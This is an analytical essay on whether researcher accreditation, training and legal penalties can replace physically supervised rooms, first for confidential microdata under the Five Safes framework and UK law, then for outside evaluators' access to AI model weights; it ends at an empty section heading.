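# Researcher accreditation and legal penalties as substitutes for physical supervision, in data services and for AI model weights

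## Background: confidential data, supervised rooms and model weights

Statistics offices, tax authorities and health services hold detailed records about people and firms that researchers want to analyse. These records are usually called microdata, and they are kept in files with a row for each person, household or business. Blurring the rows enough to make a file safe to publish removes much of its research value. According to sdcTools' *Remote access issues*, national statistics offices cannot give very detailed microdata to users outside their control without breaching confidentiality. Their first solution was a special room in the office where researchers could analyse the data but not export them.

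A service with such data can therefore bring the researcher to a guarded room or let a researcher it trusts connect from somewhere else. GESIS, a German social science institute, points out that the room gives the service control over almost everything. But researchers have to travel to it, sometimes a long way, and some cannot. Then the pandemic shut the rooms. By the time Ritchie reviewed British practice in *Home and remote access* (2024), most of the general-purpose social science services let researchers work from their own office or from home. Only the tax authority and the Northern Ireland statistics agency still required a visit. He reports that the Office for National Statistics (ONS) compensates for its weaker control over where researchers work with extra commitments from their employers.

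Companies that build advanced AI models face a similar choice. They guard the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, but some outside researchers need closer access to them than a chat window allows.

### The Five Safes

Data services mostly discuss these choices in the vocabulary of the Five Safes, a framework that divides data access decisions into projects, people, settings, data and outputs. Desai, Ritchie and Welpton, in *Five Safes*, trace it to 2003, when it served to describe the secure research centre at ONS. Each heading stands for a question that the service has to answer:

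- *Safe projects*: is this use of the data lawful, ethical and appropriate?
- *Safe people*: can the service trust these researchers to use the data properly?
- *Safe settings*: does the place or system of access prevent unauthorised use?
- *Safe data*: how easily could someone identify a person or firm from the data themselves?
- *Safe outputs*: do the results that leave the service reveal anything confidential?

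"Safe" is a matter of degree here. A file of highly detailed tax records scores poorly on safe data but may still be acceptable if the other four are strong. Desai and colleagues borrow a comparison with a graphic equaliser, in which the service sets each slider separately and then judges the sound as a whole. Replacing a supervised room with a trusted person moves the settings slider down and the people slider up.

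*Not fit for Purpose* (2020), a critical paper on the Five Safes, objects that the framework lacks any objective standard for what is and is not safe. Desai and colleagues more or less agree. They describe the assessments as subjective and count it a merit that the framework makes this plain. Whoever runs the service must therefore judge how far safeguards on people can replace safeguards on settings, so any claim that a particular swap is safe needs evidence from outside the framework.

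### Rooms, connections and copies

Physical supervision means using staff or a controlled building to control where a researcher works and what enters or leaves the room. Its standard form is the safe room, where researchers use confidential data on the service's own terminals. The room need not be at the service's headquarters. Ritchie counted 21 "SafePods" at British universities. These are metal boxes about a third the size of a shipping container, with biometric locks, CCTV cameras and a telephone to a help desk. They are open from ten to four on weekdays, and researchers may have to book weeks ahead.

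With remote access, researchers work from their own office or home while the data stay on the service's servers. They usually connect through a virtual private network, an encrypted tunnel between their organisation and the server. They can view the research environment but never receive the data file. Remote job servers are stricter. On OpenSAFELY, for example, a British platform for health records, researchers submit code and receive statistical results without seeing the records.

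A trusted research environment is a secure computing service where approved researchers analyse data they cannot freely copy out. Researchers can reach it from a safe room or over a remote connection, and staff typically check every result before it leaves. *Trusted Research* (2020), from HDR UK, Britain's national institute for health data, describes the spread of these environments as a shift from releasing data to bringing analysts to the data.

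Data services moved away from letting researchers download copies of data. With a download, the researcher receives a file under licence and keeps it on their own machine. The licence says what the data are for and how to store them, but as *Using the Five Safes* notes, researchers are sometimes careless or forgetful, so the owner has to remove more detail from the file before releasing it.

When a data service moves from a safe room to remote access, it can no longer tell who is looking over the researcher's shoulder or whether a phone is pointed at the screen. But it still holds the file, and it can log what the researcher does and check the results. If the service lets the researcher download the file, it gives up most of that control too, and protection depends largely on the researcher's own conduct.

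### What "trusted researcher" bundles together

Accreditation is a formal decision that a named person may use confidential material, based on their qualifications, training and a signed undertaking. The term "trusted researcher" groups together selection, training and liability, which are better considered separately because they guard against different risks.

Selection settles who gets in. The Bennett Institute's *The ‘Five Safes’ Framework and applying it to OpenSAFELY* (2023) lists what the platform looks for in applicants: experience with electronic health records, a track record of good research, and strong computing skills with public code to prove it. These are mostly tests of competence, and it is unclear how much they reveal about character. Desai and colleagues are harsh about services that judge applicants by job title or length of publication list. They know of no hard evidence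 for any such criterion, and they report a strong perception among data professionals that senior people are, if anything, less trustworthy. (That is a perception; nobody seems to have measured it.)

Training adds to what researchers know once they have access. OpenSAFELY, for example, gives its users documentation and a co-pilot programme. An easier alternative is to send users the rules and rely on them to read them. Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office, used to send users a detailed document on conditions of access. Desai and colleagues found it interesting but doubted that researchers read it with the same enthusiasm.

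Liability means the penalties a person faces for misusing access, such as a disciplinary hearing, the loss of data or funding, or, in some countries, prison. IHSN, an international network on household surveys, describes some data producers who create liability by hiring the outside researcher as a temporary member of staff, so that staff rules apply. If liability prevents misuse, it does so mainly through deterrence, which means preventing an act by making its expected punishment outweigh its expected gain. Deterrence requires *p* × *F* > *G*, where *p* is the offender's chance of being caught and punished, *F* is what they lose if punished, and *G* is what they stand to gain. Even a severe punishment therefore deters little if *p* is close to zero.

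According to Desai and colleagues, the great majority of problems caused by academic users are honest mistakes, and the next largest group comes from researchers who knowingly ignore a rule because it is inconvenient. Training is the natural remedy for mistakes, since a penalty can do little to deter someone who doesn't know they are breaking a rule. Penalties seem better suited to deterring deliberate shortcuts, because the researcher gains little by taking them. An insider, meaning a person who misuses access they were properly given, may have far more at stake if money or coercion is involved, so either selection has to catch them or the penalty has to be large and likely. A thief who logs in with an honest researcher's password has not been selected or trained and has not signed any agreement.

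### Model weights, and why outsiders need to get close to them

A model's developer sets its weights during training, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, stresses in *Activating ASL3 Protections* that whoever obtains the weights can use the model without the company's protections.

Llama 3.1 405B, a model whose weights Meta has published, has 405 billion parameters. They need 810 gigabytes of memory at two bytes each, or 405 gigabytes at one byte each, a common form of compression. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the compressed version needs at least eight specialised chips, which cost roughly $25,000 each. The total of $200,000, before servers and electricity, would stop most private individuals but no government.

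Outside testers usually have no access to a model's weights. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes black-box access, in which evaluators query a model and see only its outputs, as typical of most current third-party evaluations. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish two deeper levels. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next piece of text, or lets evaluators fine-tune the model (train it further) on their own data. White-box access gives evaluators access to the model's internal states and its gradients, which show how changing the weights would change the model's behaviour.

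The main argument for deeper access is that it reduces false negatives, where a tester misses a dangerous capability. An evaluator who can only ask a model questions tries a small sample of the possible inputs, so a capability that doesn't appear in testing may still exist. Access to the model's output probabilities lets the evaluator estimate directly how likely an answer is, instead of asking repeatedly and counting. Fine-tuning can reveal abilities that ordinary prompting doesn't, which gives a better idea of the worst case. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also called for independent evaluators to have access to developers' internal systems.

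None of this requires giving the researcher the file. Charnock and colleagues point out that a company can offer even white-box tools through an interface while keeping the parameters on its own servers, or can have the evaluators come on site. These arrangements resemble remote access and the safe room. However, the separation between researcher and file is less complete than with microdata, because evaluators may be able to work out a model's size and architecture from its output probabilities. With white-box access, they could perhaps recover some of the weights.

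Proposals differ a lot on how much of this risk to accept. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft from a non-profit task force, places any system that needs direct weight access in an isolated enclave within a single building. This includes systems for mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) is more permissive and suggests letting credentialed researchers download models that are scientifically useful but too risky for open release, as with biomedical repositories such as UK Biobank. Downloading is the form of access that relies most on the individual researcher. The paper acknowledges that legal terms give little practical security once weights are public, and cites the alleged military use of Meta's models against the terms of their licence. The proposal therefore presumably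 depends on vetting and security standards to keep a small group of recipients from leaking weights that a licence could not then protect.

A leak of model weights would be permanent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that once weights are available for public download, nobody can roll back all the existing copies, and the developer cannot make users adopt later fixes. The report is discussing deliberate release, but the same applies to a stolen copy. It runs on the thief's hardware, where the developer has little or no means of monitoring it. A company can close a researcher's account within minutes, but this does not disable a copy that has already left its systems.

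### How the two kinds of material differ

A microdata breach puts at risk the people whose records are in the file. Desai and colleagues even say that there is no breach unless an individual or group is identified. A leak of model weights need not expose any particular person. The developer would lose its investment, but the graver harm would come if someone used a model without safeguards for help with, say, a biological weapon. Anthropic gives this kind of misuse as its reason for stronger protections. The victims would have no relationship with the developer or with the researcher through whom the weights leaked.

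The likely thieves also differ. For official statistics, Desai and colleagues see hostile use as a serious consideration only where data are openly on the internet. This is the judgement of people who helped to build those services, and it may not apply to health or genetic records. For weights, Thiergart and colleagues plan against an operation comparable to a thousand experts with budgets of up to $1 billion and state infrastructure. This is a design assumption rather than a record of attacks. There is some evidence of interest from state-backed actors, meaning people or groups who work for, are paid by or take direction from a government. Infosecurity Magazine's *How AI Is Transforming China’s Nation-State Hacking Operations* reports that a China-aligned group has been phishing AI policy specialists at American universities, think tanks and law firms since at least April 2025. Those specialists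 are honest outsiders, much like the people an accreditation scheme would admit.

Weights are less vulnerable than microdata to partial leaks. A single row of microdata can be a complete breach, and a researcher can take it out by remembering a neighbour's diagnosis or photographing the screen. Nobody can memorise the 810 gigabytes of the full Llama file, and a small fragment of a weight file is unlikely to run as a model. Anthropic and Thiergart and colleagues both exploit this by limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. At one megabyte per second, copying out the Llama file would take a little over nine days, or half that if it were compressed to one byte per parameter, and someone might notice in that time. The guarded room protects microdata from unauthorised viewing and photography, but for weights the limit on outgoing data is the more important barrier.

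That advantage applies to the file but not to everything of value in the model. Thiergart and colleagues also list research ideas and software among the assets to protect, and people can pass on an idea in conversation. Others can also copy a model's capabilities by using its ordinary answers. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (September 2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese firms of large-scale distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. The agencies say the firms drew billions of tokens (small units of text) from American models, without needing the weights.

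The harm from leaked personal data or stolen model weights is hard to undo. A person whose medical history has become known cannot make others forget it. But a dataset covers a finite number of people, and a service that knows which researcher holds a stray copy can demand its deletion with some hope of success. Users can copy and alter stolen weights in places that no court order reaches. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the leading closed models less than a year ahead of the best open ones, which suggests that the commercial value of stolen weights fades fairly quickly, but any dangerous help the model could give remains available.

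Accreditation and penalties work on people whom a service can identify, train and punish. Data services have used them to replace part of the supervision that secure rooms provide, in a field where most failures are accidents and most users want to keep their access. Which risks can these measures control when a single stolen copy of a model's weights is enough to cause harm and the person who takes it may be working for a foreign government?

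## The argument that trusted people can replace a supervised room

The Five Safes first described a research centre that was still a proposal when it went to the ONS board at the start of 2003. Ritchie and Green recount in *Frameworks, principles and accreditation in modern data management* that the proposal's framework had only four safes: projects, people, settings and outputs. It left out data because its designers had only this one centre in mind. "Safe data" was added by 2008, when ONS wanted the framework to also cover the files it published or licensed.

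According to Desai and colleagues, the designers meant the framework to convince decision-makers. They needed convincing because a 1947 statute governed ONS's business data, and its drafters had thought only of aggregate tables. ONS found a legal route for researchers, but it excluded PhD students, among others.

The argument for letting researchers work elsewhere built up over the following years, in papers that Felix Ritchie wrote alone or with colleagues. Put together, it runs roughly like this:

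1. A service should judge its access arrangements as a whole. A weak control is acceptable if the others make up for it.
2. Every control is a scale, and turning one up further than the situation needs costs money for little benefit.
3. Restrictions carry a risk of their own, because frustrated researchers look for ways round them.
4. Researchers mostly cause trouble through mistakes and impatience, and training can reduce both.
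5. Electronic logs supervise researchers at least as well as guards and cameras do.
6. A service can therefore let trained, accredited researchers use the same detailed data from somewhere else.

In *The 'Five Safes'*, Ritchie calls the five headings "joint but several". "Several" means that a service can discuss each heading separately, while assuming that it can get the others right. Suppose someone asks an official whether researchers may use a dataset for epidemiology, and the official replies that it depends on the facility. Desai and colleagues reject that answer because the choice of computer system does not affect whether the research is ethical. The official should answer yes or no and leave the facility to its designers. "Joint" means that someone must then check all five headings together, and the service still turns down a good project if there is nowhere secure to run it.

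Ritchie compares this to eating out. A Michelin-starred restaurant and a greasy spoon can both provide a good meal, but they differ in price, quality and speed. Desai and colleagues add a kebab van, whose owner doesn't need a Michelin star and would find one expensive to earn. A service that adds safeguards beyond the minimum is similarly spending money on something it doesn't need.

The argument so far shows only that a stronger control can sometimes make up for a weaker one. The claim that trusted people can make up for a weakly controlled setting is narrower, and the framework's standard examples don't quite support it.

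### Three versions of one dataset

*The Present and Future of the Five Safes Framework* (Green and Ritchie, 2023) compares the controls a service might apply to three versions of the same dataset: a public use file on the open internet, a scientific use file that researchers download under licence, and a version inside a secure research environment.

| Version | Projects | People | Settings | Outputs | Data |
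|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public use file | None | None | None | None | Very high: full anonymisation |
| Scientific use file | Some: online application | Some: licence | Some: online guidance | None | High: for example, little geographical detail |
| Research environment | High: staff review each application | High: compulsory training | High: isolated system | High: staff check every result | Minimal: no direct identifiers such as names |

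Only anonymisation protects the public use file, because the service doesn't know who will download it. The licensed file keeps more detail, but the service still removes enough to allow for careless users. In the research environment, researchers can work with records that lack little more than names and addresses, which *Using the Five Safes* counts as safe use of very "unsafe" data.

In all three cases, the control on data is loosened or tightened to offset the others. The licensed file has a looser setting than the research environment and looser checks on people, so the service compensates by blurring the records. Desai and colleagues observe that the controls other than data tend to "move in step", and they sometimes draw all four as a single axis. The table therefore supports the view that strict checks on people and a strict setting together allow detailed data, but it contains no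 case where strict checks on people make up for a loose setting.

Desai and colleagues give a better example in the same paper, where they list the ways to reach ONS data. Any approved researcher could use the source data, minus direct identifiers, at an ONS site. Government researchers could reach the same system from their own offices. Academics could log in from university desktops to a separate service, the Secure Data Service, which held almost the same data. The last two routes gave access to data in nearly the same detail without the supervised building, which is the substitution in question. We can tell whether it went well only from the breach records.

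### Researchers as part of the security

The premises about frustration and training go back to Desai and Ritchie's *Effective researcher management* (2009), the first account of what they called active researcher management. Statistics offices had tended to see researchers as a threat to the data. Desai and Ritchie proposed treating them as part of the security model, which they thought would be more efficient and more secure. They also warned that security based on technology and a low view of human behaviour can cause the outcomes it is meant to prevent. *Effective Researcher Management* (2010), a presentation from the London School of Economics and ONS, contrasts two approaches. Under "data management", the office takes all responsibility for security and gives an anonymised file to users it regards as a risk. Under "researcher management", it trains users in data security and expects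 them to cooperate.

When trainers explain why a rule exists, researchers come to share its aim. The service can then be more tolerant, which gives researchers fewer reasons to cheat and so helps the service stay tolerant. Desai and colleagues describe the opposite from their own experience. To limit copies of a certain file, researchers could use it only on a restricted server and had to destroy every copy, including backups, at the end of the project. They responded by moving the file twice each working day, uploading it and then removing it before the overnight backup.

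Desai and colleagues treat the loop as demonstrated, but two of the four works they cite are their own. They have firmer evidence that training researchers makes output checking more efficient. When researchers have been trained, the staff who check results can use judgement instead of rigid thresholds. The first service to work this way reportedly had running costs "an order of magnitude" below those of comparable European systems, with more researchers and faster responses, though Ritchie also co-wrote the report that makes this claim. This is a case of investment in people saving effort elsewhere, but the saving was in output checks, so it is little evidence about supervised rooms.

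Still, these writers rely heavily on people. In *'Five Safes' or 'One Plus Four Safes'?*, Ritchie and Tava recommend user-centred planning, in which "Safe People is key": a service should find out who its users are and design its systems and procedures for them. They insist, though, that the framework has no built-in ranking, and report that trainees asked to rank the five safes have made good arguments for each.

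Ritchie and Green compare accreditation with a driving licence. There are rules of the road, but the state relies mainly on making sure that drivers are fit to drive, and it takes licences away from those who drive dangerously. The comparison is a good one, but dangerous driving happens in front of police, cameras and other drivers, while a researcher working at home has no such witnesses.

### When a penalty deters

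Desai and colleagues are dismissive of deterrence. They suggest that data owners like legal threats because, if something goes wrong, they can blame a researcher's unlawful act rather than their own processes. Yet services that let researchers work from home still make them sign undertakings backed by penalties, so it is worth working out when a penalty could deter misuse.

The test is the inequality given earlier, with *S* now standing for what the punishment costs the offender. A person who weighs only the chance of punishment, its cost and the gain refrains when

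*p* × *S* > *G*

Suppose a researcher may connect to the data only from her university office (the numbers in this example are invented). While away, she can either spend £300 on a trip back or break the rule and log in from a hotel. If she breaks the rule, there is a 5% chance that the service finds out and ends her career, which is worth £200,000 to her. The expected cost of cheating is 0.05 × £200,000 = £10,000, more than thirty times the £300 she would save, so she should make the trip. The trip remains the better choice as long as the chance of being caught and losing her career is above £300 ÷ £200,000 = 0.15%, or about one in 670.

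If the service can hardly tell where she is, and her chance of being caught is only one in a thousand, the expected cost falls to £200 and the hotel becomes the better choice. If *p* is zero, the expected cost is zero, even if the penalty is the loss of a career worth £2 million.

The penalty can also fail to deter her if the gain is large enough. If *p* stays at 5% and someone offers her £50,000 for a copy of the data, the expected cost is still £10,000, so she sells. The service could deter her by raising the chance of punishment above 25%. But if the offer is £1 million, even certain punishment is not enough, because the most she can lose is £200,000. Only a heavier penalty that she expects to face, such as prison, could then deter her.

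That last condition matters because *p* is really a product of two chances: that somebody detects the breach, and that somebody then punishes it. Desai and colleagues wrote in 2016 that they knew of no national statistics office that had ever pursued a criminal case against a researcher for misusing data. They found that researchers took disciplinary hearings and loss of access or funding much more seriously. The arithmetic agrees with them. If a prison term would cost a researcher the equivalent of £1 million but the chance of one is one in 100,000, the expected cost is £10. A suspension that costs her £20,000, at a chance of 5%, comes to £1,000. (These numbers are invented as well.)

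The model is crude, because researchers act on their own beliefs about *p*, which may be far from the truth, and most people also have a conscience. Whether likelihood or severity matters more in practice is a question for experiments. But the model does show an advantage of remote access that is easy to miss when the discussion is about threats. In the invented case, the researcher is tempted only because the service insists on one particular office. If the service lets her work from the hotel, the £300 gain disappears and there is nothing left to deter. Active researcher management can work in this way, by lowering *G* for honest but impatient researchers, but it does not reduce the gain from the £50,000 offer.

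### Five risks and what acts on them

The argument for trusted people is much stronger for some risks than for others. The table below compares the three parts of accreditation (selection, training and penalties) with the safe room. The entries are judgements based on how each control works, since nobody seems to have measured and compared them.

| Risk | Selection | Training | Penalties | Safe room |
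|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest error | A little: keeps out the unskilled | Yes | Hardly | Partly: staff are on hand to notice |
| Convenient shortcut | A little | Yes, if it explains the reasons | Yes, if someone would notice | Yes, though its inconvenience also invites shortcuts |
| Deliberate misuse | Partly: past conduct is some guide | Hardly | Yes, if *p* × *S* exceeds *G* | Yes: the person can take away only what they remember |
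| Coerced or recruited researcher | Partly: a check is good for the day it happens | A little: how to recognise an approach | Weakly | Yes: the same limit applies |
| Stolen credentials | No | A little: how to avoid phishing | No: they fall on the wrong person | Yes: the thief would have to turn up |

Trusted people seem able to replace a supervised room when the risk is honest error or convenient shortcuts. Training addresses both, and a room is a clumsy way to control a researcher who means well. Desai and colleagues found that such errors and shortcuts are the most common problems with academic users, which is presumably why people who run data services find the argument so persuasive.

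Deliberate misuse is harder to deal with. The Admin Data Handbook's *Physically Protecting Sensitive Data* treats it as a risk of granting access to any outsider, and cites the Facebook–Cambridge Analytica affair as an example of misuse by authorised users. The handbook relies partly on choosing safe people and partly on contractual and legal sanctions, but it adds that restrictive access arrangements also help, so it in effect recommends a supervised room, or something like it, alongside the penalties.

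A penalty is a weaker deterrent when someone is recruiting or coercing the researcher. A recruiter can raise *G* by offering money, or can threaten the researcher with something worse than losing a career. A recruiter working for a foreign government may also offer a home beyond the reach of the courts, which lowers *p*. A harsh penalty can even help the recruiter, because a researcher who has already broken a small rule has more to fear from exposure. Selection might catch someone in debt or with a doubtful history, but only if the problem exists on the day of the check.

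A penalty can reduce the risk from stolen credentials only through its effect on honest researchers, who may take more care of their passwords if they are answerable for losing them. But as *Not fit for Purpose* points out, an intruder who compromises the user's own machine can get round a remote system's protections, and a skilled attack can succeed even against a careful researcher.

Remote access gives up only part of the supervised room's protection, since the file stays on the service's server. For survey data, that loss may be tolerable if most users are honest and each thief could copy only a few screens. For model weights, the last two rows of the table matter most, and selection, training and penalties are all weakest there.

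### Where detection comes from

The table treats penalties and the room as separate controls, but a penalty depends on somebody noticing the breach, and supervising the room was one way to notice it. *Not fit for Purpose*, by Chris Culnane, Benjamin Rubinstein and David Watts, makes a similar point about audits. It observes that many breaches start with curiosity about a neighbour, a friend or a partner, and that the temptation is strong when discovery is unlikely. Regular audits of what people look up make users behave better. So how far a service can trust its people depends partly on its settings.

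Green and Ritchie's version of the framework has the same dependence. Their questions under safe settings include whether the service is likely to detect mistakes by authorised users. If detection belongs to the setting, a service that loosens the setting may also lower *p*, and so weaken the penalty it was relying on to compensate.

In a hypothetical example, a researcher who photographs her screen has a 5% chance of being caught in a staffed room and a 0.1% chance at home. If being caught would cost her £200,000, the expected cost of taking the photograph is £10,000 in the room and £200 at home. To raise the expected cost at home to £10,000, the service would need a penalty worth £10 million to her, and few researchers have that much to lose.

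Desai and colleagues would dispute the starting figure. In their experience, nobody regularly watches the CCTV in supervised rooms, and electronic supervision with audit logs can be much more effective. HDR UK's *SAFE People* specification applies the same idea, requiring research environments to record all user access for audit and to be able to bar users who break the rules, with a right of appeal.

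Both sides are probably right, but about different acts. If a researcher looks up her neighbour, the log records the query wherever she is sitting, and an auditor who reads the log is more likely to catch her than a guard across the room. Letting her work from home need not lower *p* for that kind of misuse, and may raise it if the service improves its logs at the same time. A photograph of the screen leaves no trace on the server, and neither does a colleague reading over her shoulder. If she lends someone her login, the log may show only her name and nothing unusual. *Not fit for Purpose* adds another example, software that captures screens and extracts the data automatically, which it describes as easy in one passage and as costly and risky in another.

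The comparison also depends on how well each service runs its controls. An audited log is better than a room with an unwatched camera, but if nobody reads the log, a staffed room is better. Desai and colleagues show that physical supervision was often weaker than it looked, which is a fair argument against idealising it, but this does not mean that the logs replacing it are monitored any better.

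### Critics and defenders

*Not fit for Purpose*, the main published attack on the framework, objects chiefly to substituting one safeguard for another. Culnane, Rubinstein and Watts replace the image of a graphic equaliser with a house of cards, in which one card can bring down several others. People are the most critical card. An untrustworthy researcher can write a false project description and then use the data for something else. She can also defeat a remote system that, in their view, is only secure while its users choose to respect it. Banning her afterwards does not undo the harm. In a submission on the Australian data-sharing bill, Culnane and Rubinstein raise the related case of an accredited party that dishonestly shares data outside its agreement.

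They also doubt that anyone can identify safe people. Defence and intelligence agencies spend heavily on vetting staff, and some of those staff still betray them. People's motives also change after they are vetted. A statistics office or a university has less experience of vetting and a smaller budget for it.

Green and Ritchie dismiss the paper as an attack on a "straw man". They say the critics treat "safe" as an absolute standard, prove that no absolute standard is possible, and then declare the framework broken. This objection has some merit, but it doesn't answer the critics' complaint that the framework has no objective standard. Green and Ritchie readily concede that point, as Desai and colleagues did, and count the lack of numbers as a strength because it makes people weigh evidence.

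On whether the safes are independent, the two sides are closer than their tone suggests. Desai and colleagues headed a passage of their 2016 paper "Dimensions are independent" and called this essential to using the framework. In 2023 Green and Ritchie wrote that independence is one of the few things the safes "very definitely" lack. The two statements are compatible if the first is about how to run a meeting and the second about how risk behaves. A committee can discuss people on Monday and settings on Tuesday, even though each affects the other. Green and Ritchie put the second point in symbols. A simple trade-off would be

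safe use = *f*(people, setting)

whereas in reality, they say, it is closer to

safe use = *f*(people | setting, setting | people)

where the bar means "given". How likely a researcher is to make a mistake depends on the computer system, and how well the system's controls work depends on the researcher's training. They conclude that there is no linear trade-off, only a complicated relationship with "unknown values in every place". They add that the risks can also jump, since a secure facility presents a different kind of risk from a licensed download.

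This concession weakens the case for substitution more than Green and Ritchie acknowledge. If nobody knows how the two controls interact, nobody can say how much extra training makes up for the lack of a supervised room. Practitioners still describe the framework as a trade between controls. *What makes a Safe Haven safe?*, published by EPCC, which runs the systems behind Scotland's national safe haven for public data, presents it as a way to balance technical risks against "bad actors".

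Culnane, Rubinstein and Watts also argue that the Five Safes framework encourages box-ticking and lets organisations assess themselves. Green and Ritchie reply that these are faults of implementation. They scornfully call a British government body's claim to be "Five Safes compliant" meaningless. Their reply is reasonable, but a framework that a careless organisation can satisfy this easily gives outsiders little assurance about any particular service.

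Other assessments of the Five Safes have been more favourable. In *The Five Safes as a Privacy Context*, Bailie and Gong (2025) map it onto contextual integrity, a theory that judges a flow of information by such things as who sends it, who receives it and on what terms. They find ambiguities in the framework but also useful, specialised guidance for statistics offices. OSR, Britain's statistics regulator, calls the framework a "huge success story" in *The success and potential evolution of the 5 Safes model* but also recommends a review of it.

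Success so far is a reasonable guide to the risk of mistakes and shortcuts, which happen often enough for a service to learn from them, but a poor guide to the risk of rare betrayals. Green and Ritchie list "the likelihood of an authorised user selling market-sensitive information" among the things that nobody can know, which they intend as a warning against false precision. The warning is a good one, but *G* is large in this case, and an AI company deciding whether to give an outside evaluator access to its weights has even less experience to go on.

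## United Kingdom rules: accreditation, home access and penalties

The United Kingdom has put researcher accreditation into statute, so its rules set out in some detail what a service requires before it lets anyone work outside a safe room. The scheme has accredited more than 6,400 researchers to work in 12 secure computing environments on nearly 1,300 projects, according to ONS's *Digital Economy Act 2017* consultation (2026).

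### The conditions for releasing data

The *Digital Economy Act 2017* lets public authorities release information to researchers, except for health and adult social care data. Section 64 sets six conditions for releasing information that relates to a particular person, and the Act counts a company as a person:

1. The data must not name anyone, and it must not be reasonably likely that someone could work out whom a record describes, even by combining it with other information.
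2. Everyone who prepares the data must take reasonable steps to minimise accidental disclosure of identities and to prevent deliberate disclosure.
3. The release must come from the public authority or from someone involved in preparing the data.
4. The research must have accreditation.
5. Everyone who prepares, receives or uses the data must have accreditation too.
6. Those who prepare and release the data must have regard to an official code of practice.

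None of the six mentions where the researcher works. Parliament left that to the bodies that run the secure environments and to the authorities that own the data. An owner can also refuse, since research use under the Act is always at the data owner's discretion, according to the UK Statistics Authority's *Accessing Data via the Research Accreditation Framework*.

The UK Statistics Authority, whose executive office is ONS, accredits researchers, peer reviewers, projects and "processors" (the bodies that prepare the data or host them for researchers) under section 71, and can withdraw accreditation. It must publish its conditions, its grounds for withdrawal and registers of the people it has accredited. The Act requires it to check that a processor is "a fit and proper person" for the work, but does not require this check for researchers. The Authority could add its own character test for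 researchers after consultation, but so far it has not.

### What the criminal law punishes

Section 66 makes it an offence for a researcher to disclose information that could identify a particular person, if the researcher knows that the disclosure breaks the rules or is reckless about whether it does. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. Exceptions include disclosures to others working on the same research, to accredited peer reviewers, under court orders, and for whistleblowing or journalism in the public interest.

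The section 66 offence requires disclosure, so it does not cover every misuse of the data. Suppose a researcher who may use a schools dataset only from her university office opens it in a hotel. She has not committed the offence, because she has disclosed nothing. If a stranger in the lobby reads a record over her shoulder, she may have committed it, but only if the record could be traced to someone and she was at least reckless. If she works out which record belongs to her neighbour's child and tells no one, section 66 does not apply, although other laws might.

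The first condition is meant to ensure that researchers never receive identifiable data, but its test differs from the offence's. Data can go to a researcher if identification is not *reasonably likely*, whereas the offence covers information from which an identity *can* be deduced, alone or with other published information. A record may therefore be safe enough to release to a researcher and still be a crime to pass on. This is sensible, since a determined researcher can often identify someone a careful statistician thought was well hidden.

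The rules for tax data are stricter. Data from HM Revenue and Customs fall under a separate offence in section 67, not section 66. Under section 67, the prosecution does not have to prove that the researcher knew or was reckless. Instead, the researcher has to prove a reasonable belief that the disclosure was lawful or that the information was already lawfully public. Section 67 also lacks the exceptions for whistleblowing and journalism. But it covers only the researcher and those who received the information for the research or for peer review, while section 66 extends to anyone who later receives it, directly or indirectly.

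An older law, the *Statistics and Registration Service Act 2007*, covers data that ONS holds for its own work. Section 39 forbids ONS staff, and anyone who has received personal information from them, to disclose it. It also lets approved researchers use unpublished ONS data, and the Authority applies one set of accreditation criteria to both Acts. The UK Statistics Authority's *Research Accreditation Panel Minutes* (2019) record that the panel agreed to automatically accredit people with the older "approved researcher" status. One accredited person may therefore face three different offences, depending on where a dataset came from.

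| | Section 66 | Section 67 | Section 39 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose data | Most public authorities | HM Revenue and Customs | ONS |
| Researcher's state of mind | Prosecution must prove knowledge or recklessness | Researcher must prove reasonable belief | Reasonable belief is a defence |
| Maximum prison term | Two years | Set by a 2005 statute on the tax authority | Two years |

Ritchie found that the tax authority still required researchers to visit in person in 2024, even though its data are protected by the strictest offence. If legal liability could replace physical supervision, it should have been among the first to drop this requirement. The most likely explanation is that it regards its data as especially sensitive and wants both protections, which counts against the idea that services substitute one for the other.

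The hotel case matters more for home working. The threat of losing access, which comes from the terms of accreditation and from contracts, keeps researchers in the approved place. People who defend remote access often mention that researchers can go to prison, but that penalty is for disclosure.

### Who qualifies

The current criteria, set out in the UK Statistics Authority's *Research Code of Practice and Accreditation Criteria* (2018), require a researcher to have either a degree with a significant proportion of mathematics or statistics, or at least three years of quantitative research experience. The researcher must also agree to take any training the Authority requires, appear on a public register and sign a declaration promising to protect confidentiality. Accreditation lasts five years.

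In practice ONS asks for a degree at lower second class or above. Applicants must also pass an assessment at the end of Safe Researcher Training, a free course that covers data security, personal responsibility, the Five Safes and checking results for disclosure. They must pass it again when they renew their accreditation.

Someone who does not meet the criteria can get provisional accreditation for three years. A fully accredited colleague from the same organisation must agree to direct the researcher's work on every project and to take responsibility if the researcher breaches the declaration. This is a form of supervision, but the colleague does not have to be in the room.

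Under these conditions, applicants must show that they can do statistics and have learned the rules. Staff also verify their identity and qualifications. The published conditions do not require a criminal record check or any inquiry into debts or foreign ties. The 2018 criteria do require security clearance for people who process the data before researchers see it, which suggests that the Authority considered vetting and reserved it for those who handle names and addresses. Accrediting researchers without such vetting may be proportionate when the data is de-identified, but British accreditation therefore provides very little evidence of whether a person could be bribed or pressured.

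The Authority can also suspend or withdraw accreditation if a researcher breaks a data access agreement, brings the scheme into disrepute, or has "facilitated or negligently enabled" a non-accredited person's access to identifiable data. Negligence is a lower standard than the recklessness that section 66 requires, so the researcher in the hotel lobby could lose her accreditation for carelessness that is not an offence under that section. She could also lose it for breaking her access agreement, even if nobody saw the screen.

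### The 2026 consultation

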